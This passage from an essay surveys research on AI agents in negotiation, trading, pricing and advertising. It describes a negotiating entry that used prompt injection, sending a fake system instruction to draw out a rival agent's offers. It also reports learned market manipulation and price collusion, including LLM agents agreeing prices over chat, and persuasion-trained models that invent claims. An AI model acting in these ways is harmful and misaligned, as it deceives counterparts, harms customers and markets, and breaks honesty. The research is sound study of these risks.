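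A negotiating agent can be warm without being honest. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful entry called Therapist 2.0, whose author told it to build rapport above all else and then use whatever it learned by listening to extract "every drop of value". A system trained on results could easily develop the same manner, so a pleasant tone is weak evidence of an agent's aims.

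Another entry, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which courts have begun to punish. It sent the other agent a message disguised as a system instruction, telling it to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and falsely assuring it that the sender would not see the answer. Inject+Voss then used the answer to bargain and was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall placing. NegoMate won the competition without prompt injection. Before each negotiation, it privately worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and left its counterparts unusually satisfied. Keeping its reasoning private would rate a neutral 2 on the honesty scale from the rice experiment.

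The agents met only once per negotiation, so a reputation for underhanded tactics could not affect later dealings. The findings on warmth are also correlations across the instructions people chose to write. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

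### Bargaining for real people

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to negotiate with individually, so an agent's systematic errors spread across many contracts along with its gains.

For private buyers and sellers, the most informative field test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 to spend in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents did all the bargaining without consulting them again. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls.

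Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction.

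This was a friendly market among colleagues, run by the company that makes the agents, and strangers with more at stake might behave differently. But if people can't tell when a weaker agent has cost them a few dollars, they probably can't tell when an honest one has. That could protect honest agents, since few customers would notice the loss. It could equally leave the choice of agent to companies that do measure profit.

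Agents can also fail their own clients in simpler ways. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated a discount from about $1,000 and bought the phone for $900. Checking a price against a spending limit requires only the offer, so a few lines of ordinary code could have blocked the purchase.

### A truthful offer at a computed price

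A negotiating agent could follow a fixed rule instead of searching for the most profitable thing to say. It would compute a fair price, offer it with true reasons, and refuse anything beyond its client's limit. This objective is output-directed, because a reviewer could check the arithmetic and the reasons as soon as the agent made the offer, and the score would not depend on whether the other side accepted.

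The rule's cost depends mostly on where the fair price comes from. The table again uses a buyer and a seller whose limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from $1.00 to $2.00. It gives their average gains in cents per meeting, counting meetings without a trade as zero.

| How they bargain | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both state their true limits and split the difference | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
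| Seller states her true limit, buyer makes the best of it | 3.7 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Both exaggerate, as in the equilibrium above | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Both accept or refuse a fixed price of $1.50 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

Both sides do better if they both tell the truth than if they both exaggerate. But a truthful seller who meets a shrewd buyer earns barely half of what she would get in equilibrium. The buyer gains more than she loses, so her honesty still raises the total, but her client is worse off. The loss would matter more in a market where agents that mislead win business and others copy them.

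The fixed price is harder to manipulate. It is based on public market information, not on what either party says, so neither gains by lying about its limit. Each side earns about 11% less than in the equilibrium. The fixed price also prevents some trades that would benefit both sides, such as one between a seller who would take $1.60 and a buyer who would pay $1.90. These figures depend on the assumed spread of limits and on the other side believing that the agent will walk away.

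A negotiator that computes its price can still bargain aggressively. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), custom Bayesian agents, which revise their estimates as evidence comes in, earned more than people or language models by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. To produce restraint, the formula has to aim at fairness, and developers have to choose it for that reason rather than try many formulas and keep the one that earned the most.

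Requiring "true reasons" also allows an agent to mislead by choosing which true statements to make. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes such selective emphasis among the deceptive behaviours it studies. The rule would need to specify which facts to give, such as the same recent market prices in every negotiation.

A fixed price gives up the most value when the parties have more than a price to settle. A tenant may care about the moving date and the landlord about the length of the lease, and both gain if each gives way on the other's priority. To find that exchange, the agent has to learn what the other side wants, which gives the other side a reason to feign interest in things it doesn't value, as the agents did with the hats and balls. Binding agreements help with a different problem, broken promises. In *Negotiation and honesty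 in artificial intelligence methods*, Diplomacy agents negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. Such a contract would have held Cicero to its promise to England, but it can't establish whether the landlord really cares about the length of the lease.

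## Trading and pricing: prices that move in response

A trader on a stock exchange doesn't have to persuade anyone, because she trades with whoever accepts the price. But other people react to her trades, and a large purchase usually raises the price she pays. The economist Albert Kyle explained why in a 1985 model, which Tran and Yu restate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). In it, one trader knows what an asset is really worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell at random. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sees only the total of their orders. He can't tell who knows something, but heavy buying is some evidence that the asset is worth more, so he raises the price in proportion to the total.

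Suppose the asset is worth $10 more than its current price, and each share bought raises the price of the whole order by half a cent. The trader's expected profit from buying $x$ shares is

$$(10 - 0.005x)\,x,$$

which is highest at 1,000 shares. That order raises the price by $5, which leaves $5 a share, or $5,000 in all. A trader who ignored her effect on the price would expect to make $10 on every share and would buy without limit. At 2,000 shares her profit would be gone, and at 3,000 she would lose $15,000.

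She has to forecast how the market will respond, but a single number describes that response, so she doesn't need to model any individual. In Kyle's equilibrium, each share moves the price by $\sigma_v/(2\sigma_u)$, where $\sigma_v$ is the typical gap between the asset's value and its price, and $\sigma_u$ is the typical size of the noise traders' combined order. With a gap of $10 and noise orders of 1,000 shares, that is half a cent per share. If noise trading doubled, her order would be harder to notice, each share would move the price half as much, and her best order would be 2,000 shares. The price rise only costs her money, so she has no reason to cause more of it than she must.

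### Execution and spoofing

Many trading programs carry out purchases that someone else has chosen. A pension fund might decide to buy 1,000 shares and leave a program to get them cheaply, a task called execution. The program forecasts how the market will respond to its orders and tries to limit how much they move the price. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published the standard model of execution in 2000. It separates temporary impact, which affects the price of one trade only, from permanent impact, which shifts the price for later trades too. If each share in an order temporarily raises the price of that order by half a cent, buying all 1,000 shares at once adds $5 to the price of each, or $5,000 in total. Ten orders of 100 shares add only 50 cents to each, or $500 in total. But buying more slowly leaves more time for the price to rise for other reasons, so the program weighs the expected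 cost against that risk.

In spoofing, a trader tries to make other traders respond. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, describe it as placing spurious orders to mislead traders who watch the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Someone who wants to buy cheaply might post large sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders see these orders, expect the price to fall, and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the sell orders. This works only on traders who draw conclusions from the order book.

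American law has banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition depends on intent because honest traders often cancel orders as prices change. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to violate the ban. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under this law. The evidence included testimony from the programmer he had hired to build his trading program.

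A firm that trains a system on profit may get a market-manipulating program it never asked for. The legal scholar Gregory Scopino has argued that someone who builds a trading AI without meaning it to manipulate the market may not be liable under American rules if the AI does so anyway, as Mizuta (2020) recounts in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* European Union law has less of a gap because it also covers orders likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended.

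### Manipulation learned from profit

Mizuta, who works at an asset management company, tested whether a program would discover market manipulation without anyone intending it. He simulated a market in one stock with 900 ordinary traders, who weighed the stock's underlying value, its recent price trend and a random element. The program was a list of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, started with 10,000 random lists. In each of 1,500 generations it ranked the lists only by profit, kept the top 400 and replaced many of the others with altered combinations of those 400.

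The winning program used a "pump and dump" that nobody had suggested. It bought heavily at the start, which pushed up the price. The trend-followers treated this as a sign of further gains and kept buying after the program had slowed down. The program then sold them its shares at the higher price.

Mizuta also ran the search as a backtest, in which a program trades against a fixed record of past prices. Its orders could not move those prices, so it could not profit from misleading trend-followers. The winning program bought a stock that was trading below its underlying value.

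The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge from a search for profit, but not how often it would. Mizuta ran the full search once, against ordinary traders who behaved identically in every trial unless the program's own orders changed the price. He also let the weight on the price trend go as high as 100 but capped the weights on the other two factors at 1, which probably made it unusually easy to push prices up.

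Manipulation can also be profitable when the trades lose money. Many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market trades. Suppose a contract pays a trader $1 million for each dollar on the benchmark. If she loses $5,000 on purchases that lift the benchmark by two cents, she gains $20,000 on the contract. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a trader with outside holdings tied to the benchmark among traders who had none. It tested both simple manipulative strategies and strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more on the benchmark, at the expense of anyone with the opposite position. The researchers had built in the incentive to manipulate, so the learning system only had to find out how to act on it.

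Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market that a trader can exploit even if nobody follows trends. In their version of Almgren and Chriss's model, a trade ten times as large has only about 26% more permanent impact. In the extreme case, every trade moves the price by $1, whatever its size. Ten purchases of 100 shares then lift the price from $100 to $110, at an average cost of $104.50 per share. Selling all 1,000 shares in one trade at about $110 makes a profit of $5,500, minus the temporary impact of the trades.

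The researchers trained an agent on 500 simulated trading periods without telling it how prices respond. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one, when the rules required it to hold no shares. At moderate volatility, it made money and outperformed a method that was given the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from data. At high volatility, neither could reliably profit. The reward at each step was the price times the quantity bought, minus a cost, which directly encouraged the agent to buy. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. This result is therefore weaker evidence than Mizuta's that a system will find manipulation unprompted.

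### Why rivals might hold back

Learning systems can also raise their profits by competing less. Suppose two traders in the Kyle example both know the asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each share they buy still moves the price by half a cent. They are in much the same position as the two firms that chose how much to produce.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
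| Each takes the other's order as given | 667 | 667 | $6.67 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| Both hold back | 500 | 500 | $5.00 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| A cheats | 750 | 500 | $6.25 | $2,813 | $1,875 |

If both hold back, each earns an eighth more, and the price reflects only half of what they know instead of two-thirds. But either can gain another $313 by cheating with an extra 250 shares. The arrangement lasts only if each punishes the other for cheating, for example if B responds to A by returning to 667 shares. Each round of that costs A $278 compared with holding back, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable. In a real market B might not notice, because A's extra 250 shares move the price by $1.25, while random orders of 1,000 shares move it by $5.

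Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices or profits high in this way without an agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn it. In their simulations, competing sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total profit from charging price $a$ when recent prices were $s$. After each round, the program updates one entry:

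$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new set of recent prices, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight on future profits. The last term accounts for those future profits, which depend on how the rival reacts, so the estimate for a price cut comes to include the effect of any retaliation.

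The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. They usually settled on prices well above the competitive level but somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Some collusion survived with three or four sellers. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which Calvano and colleagues acknowledged as an important caveat.

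Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar result for informed traders in a version of Kyle's market. Their programs earned more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent". According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the programs in some markets learned to threaten punishment, while in others they shared a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a program loses money on a large order because of random trading, it may stop placing large orders, even though they are profitable on average. When all the programs make this mistake, each profits because the others trade too little.

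### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each was given past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program. In 42 runs, prices typically rose above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the goal of long-run profit, the firms came close to monopoly profits. A version pointing out that lower prices usually sell more led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

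To find out why, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so avoiding a price war seems to be part of the reason. This does not show that the rival would have started one.

Tran and Yu tested for this directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other seller's behaviour in the two versions. In small language models, they found that very similar outcomes can have different causes. A model trained against a rival that always copied its last price learned to keep its own price high. Another, trained against a rival that often undercut it, learned to match the cuts. When each model played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But only the second pair responded to a price cut,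 and the response made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

In trading, Tran and Yu found that Q-learning programs had moved 86% of the way from competitive behaviour to that of a cartel, a group of competitors that maximises its joint profit. Yet when one program traded more aggressively, its profit rose and its rivals did not react. Programs that counted only the current round's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less aggressively. This supports the learning-bias explanation for that market. One language model reached cartel-level profits by ordering a quantity equal to the number its instructions gave as the asset's value, and it did the same when it had no rival.

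Fish and colleagues had reported that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-4. When Tran and Yu retested it, it did match a rival's price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Their sessions were shorter than the original ones. Other models often wrote about price wars but never waged one.

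Researchers disagree about how much the cause of high prices matters. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices harm customers whatever produces them, so regulators should look at prices. Tran and Yu reply in effect that the remedy depends on the cause. A new competitor can undercut sellers who charge too much out of habit and keep the customers, but may not find it worthwhile to try if the sellers punish price cuts.

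### Doubts about real markets

*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) makes the most detailed case against alarm. They find that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to a firm. Collusion also requires competitors to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. Firms that coordinated so closely would probably need an explicit agreement, which competition law already covers. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a commentary on the trading study, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement. The objection is fair as a point about language and perhaps about blame, but other traders lose the same amount whatever the practice is called.

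The objection about speed does not apply to language models, though the one about similarity partly does. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in a simulated market where the language models were versions of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| One patient model, one that cares only about the short term | 10% |
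| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, and so did having four or five sellers. A difference in model size had little effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. If many firms bought the same pricing agent from the same supplier, their situation would be closer to the cases where collusion held up than to those where it weakened.

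Keppo and colleagues report a study of German petrol stations in which Stephanie Assad and co-authors found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it, which is the pattern expected from collusion. Fish and colleagues cite another study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Neither result shows what the software had learned, and firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their markups. Simulations establish that learning systems can raise prices without an agreement, and the evidence from real markets is consistent with this, but nobody has yet traced high prices in a real market to strategies that such systems learned on their own.

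### A bounded order and an open-ended goal

The instruction "buy 1,000 shares by four o'clock at the least cost" specifies what to buy, how much and by when. An execution program that may only buy can't pump and dump, because it never sells. It could still gain from spoofing if its score depended on the price it actually paid. Fake sell orders that lowered the price by ten cents a share would save it $100. To prevent this, the designer can forbid sell orders and score the buying schedule against a record of past prices, as in Mizuta's backtest.

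Past prices alone would give the program no reason to split up the order, so the designer also needs to add a fixed charge for the size of each trade. Almgren and Chriss's temporary impact would serve. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' notation, if $v_t$ is the amount traded at step $t$ and $\kappa$ is the charge, then buying and later selling the same shares has an expected result of

$$-\kappa \sum_t v_t^2,$$

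which is always a loss when there is no permanent impact. The program learns to trade gently and has nothing to gain by moving the price. Anyone with the price record can check its schedule before it places an order, so the objective is output-directed. The schedule may cost somewhat more than one from a program that learned how the real market responds. The loss should be small if permanent impact is roughly proportional to trade size, because the total permanent impact then costs about the same however the program divides the order.

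"Maximise profit" sets no such limits. It equally rewards profit from a good forecast, from trend-followers the program has misled, and from a rival that is afraid to compete. For a seller, one partial remedy is to count only the current round's profit, which leaves out the rival's later reactions. Tran and Yu's pricing models trained this way settled near the competitive price, even against the two rivals that had led other models to keep prices high. But the short-sighted Q-learning traders still held back, so removing the incentive does not guarantee a competitive outcome.

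Describing the task as execution also doesn't help prevent price fixing if the goal is still profit. The LessWrong post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an experiment in which the instructions called each model a pure execution algorithm and told it to maximise its cumulative profit. Models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to fix prices, and one wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

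## Marketing: training on what audiences choose

A shopkeeper who wants an advertisement usually can't specify which words will bring people in, whereas a pension fund can tell a program exactly how many shares to buy. The shopkeeper can show a writing program examples of good advertisements, or let it learn from how customers react. The program writes text in both cases, but the two methods train it toward different goals.

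Meta illustrates its tool for advertisers with the text "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." In the first kind of training, experts rewrite many advertisements like this one, perhaps shortening them or turning them into questions. Training then adjusts the program to make it more likely to produce the experts' versions. The experts have their own ideas about what sells, but the objective is output-directed because a reviewer can compare the program's text with theirs before it runs, and nobody has to show the rewrites to a customer.

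In the second kind, the advertiser shows customers two versions of the text and counts the clicks on each. From many such pairs, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which texts will get more clicks. The writing program then drafts new texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring drafts more likely. The program now keeps the phrase about the weekend only if it helps attract clicks. The score is a forecast of other people's reactions, like the law firm's forecast of the judge's, so the program learns to write whatever gets clicks.

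Training a program to imitate examples can have the same effect if the audience's choices determine the examples. This happens when the advertiser keeps only the drafts that sold best and trains the program to imitate them.

### Meta's test on Facebook

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of training with real advertisers. Both models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's language model. One was trained to imitate curated rewrites, some by a larger model and some by human contractors. The other, AdLlama, had the same training and then learned from clicks.

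The click data came from advertisers who had tried several hand-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. This gave about 7 million pairs in which only the text could explain the difference in clicks. The reward model gives each text $y$, written for an original advertisement $x$, a score $r(x,y)$. It puts the probability that $y_1$ gets a higher click rate than $y_2$ at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

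On new pairs, it picked the better text about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. AdLlama's training then maximised the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y).$$

Here KL measures how far AdLlama has moved from the program it started as, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the two penalties. The last term keeps the texts from growing too long. Only the first term concerns readers, and it does not measure whether the text is true.

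For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a comparison program, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The 95% range for the increase is wide, from under 1% to about 13%. The reward model used to train AdLlama was not much better than guessing, but it was enough to produce a commercial gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

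Meta trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal, but a text that promises more than the shop offers can attract clicks without leading to purchases. When training went on too long, the predicted click rate kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore chose an earlier version, with help from a separate reward model and human raters. An invented discount would be harder to spot than repetition because it would look like good copy. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so they could have rejected false claims about their own products, but Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views and numbers of advertisements, not accuracy.

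### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for harms as well as gains. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For all three tasks, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a text, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the version that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict the audience's comments.

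They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% of these contests after rejection fine-tuning, while Qwen's won only 50.1%. Qwen did best on social media, where its posts won 57.5% after training on text feedback. The larger GPT-4o checked the texts for five kinds of harm, and the table gives the share it flagged.

| Harm | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
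|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaigns | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populism in campaigns | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
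| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Most of the rates rose, but the paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was because it combines results from different models and training methods. It pairs Llama's 6.3% increase in sales, which came from rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, which came from training Llama with text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. In the election figures, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the rises in disinformation and populism are Qwen's. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method. The "increase in sales" is also a margin over an even split between two pitches for the same product,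 so it doesn't mean that customers bought more.

The 14.0% rise is about three more flagged pitches in 1,024, and most of it comes from one run of the check. Over three runs, GPT-4o flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. The evidence that Qwen's disinformation on social media rose is much stronger, because the rate nearly tripled and barely varied between runs. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, even though its posts became more popular.

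The checks were also rough. The disinformation check flagged numbers that were missing from a text's source. It could catch a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78, but not a false claim without numbers. The populism check flagged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate can use honestly. One pitch counted as misrepresentation praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description never mentioned silicone.

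El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again. On average, disinformation in campaigns did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. This version gives better evidence about misrepresentation than the headline figure does. After training with text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run of the trained model had a higher rate than every run of the untrained one. But Qwen, trained with the same method and audience, won nearly 58% of its sales contests while its misrepresentation rate stayed at about 1.2%.

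El and Zou don't discuss another pattern in their social media results. After text feedback, both models had disinformation rates of about 5% with either audience, although Qwen had started well below that and Llama above it. Perhaps these audiences preferred posts with a certain density of numbers, and training moved both models towards it. If so, outcome training can make a model more or less accurate, depending on where it starts.

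El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the gain carries over to people. However, participants saw only the two pitches, so they could not tell which claims were true.

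Developers can refuse some training of this kind. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The harms were much larger in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026). Their models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could count claims that the prosecutor had made up. The same model also played a juror and stated the probability that it would convict after each of three exchanges. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in that probability:

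$$\mu_3 - \mu_0.$$

With a juror who started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 37 to 86 for an eight-billion-parameter model. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues had them sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks the models had not been trained on.

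Some of these invented claims may not have been lies. When Wei and colleagues showed the models their own false claims and asked whether the evidence supported them, the models sometimes answered yes, and did so more often as training went on. Training the models to recognise false claims worked almost perfectly but hardly changed how often they used dishonest or coercive tactics.

Subtracting points for these tactics cut their use by more than half after 200 training steps. With the penalty, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by only about a quarter, whereas training without it increased the shift by three-quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one. Results were better when the models first learned from clean examples by GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

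*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on people. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about political issues and measured their opinions before and after. They also used GPT-4o to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

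They trained open models in two ways. The first trained the models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This didn't significantly change persuasion, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. The second used a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the person's mind. The program drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The results may differ because copying teaches a general style, while picking replies one by one selects for their effect on the person in the conversation.

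Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

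### Honest improvements also sell

An advertiser could reply that customers respond to good writing and useful facts, so their choices partly measure quality. Some evidence supports this. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across their experiments, models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but false claims did not help more than true ones. Wei and colleagues also found that logical arguments were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. False claims may therefore be a by-product of training for persuasion, and a model that made as many accurate claims might be just as persuasive.

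However, that model would not earn a higher reward. Suppose 3.1% of people click on the bookshop's advertisement. Adding, truthfully, that the shop stays open until nine on Saturdays raises this to 3.3%. Adding, falsely, that everything is half price also raises it to 3.3%. Training on clicks reinforces both lines equally, and the false one is easier to write because it requires no research into the shop. If the false line gets 3.5%, training reinforces it more.

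Audience feedback measures quality only as far as people can judge it when they respond. Someone who buys a watch case finds out what it is made of when it arrives, so training a program on returns or repeat orders would discourage it from falsely claiming that the case is silicone. Such training would do little to discourage a false claim that experts recommend the case, because few buyers will ever check.

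### When the reader is a model

AI agents now shop for people, so sellers also write for the agents. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, by analogy with writing web pages to rank well in search engines. For sellers writing for these agents, the simulated audience that El and Zou used in place of people would be close to the real one.

Honest rewriting can work here too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked a model to improve one product's description for AI shoppers without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopper. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one phone case gained 23.6 points. It is hard to know how much of the gain reflects better information, because the same shoppers strongly preferred products in certain positions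 on the page. One shopper was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much more an AI shopper will pay for a product because of one added sentence. The researchers gave the shopper two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the shopper chose it only half the time. In six of the combinations they tested, the shopper picked the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, yet the sentence's value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. One of the largest premiums went to a product whose description said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when its rival's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The two sentences state the same fact,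 so the premium can't reflect better quality.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether sales reward quality, because they knew how good each product was. They set up two markets, each with ten real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, and ran every tool on every target to find out which questions it could answer. A seller agent wrote each tool's description, and buyer agents chose between tools using only the descriptions. The sellers' only stated goal was to be selected more often. Before each of 19 rewrites, the sellers saw an example of their tool's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. The experiment involved no training, so the sellers could react only to what they saw in that round.

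Tang and colleagues tested five models as sellers, and all five advertised more and more types of data, including some that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, this did buyers little harm. The share of questions that buyers got answered never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher, because longer lists of features helped buyers identify the capable tools.

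With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, the descriptions stopped being useful. On Amazon, they ended up averaging 4.7 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Sellers copied the most popular descriptions until they all looked alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. Buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from about 89% to 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. One tool, a database of seller contacts, could answer none of the questions, and buyers chose it only in rounds when its description presented it as a tool for collecting product data. These descriptions contained no hidden text, unlike the court filings with hidden commands.

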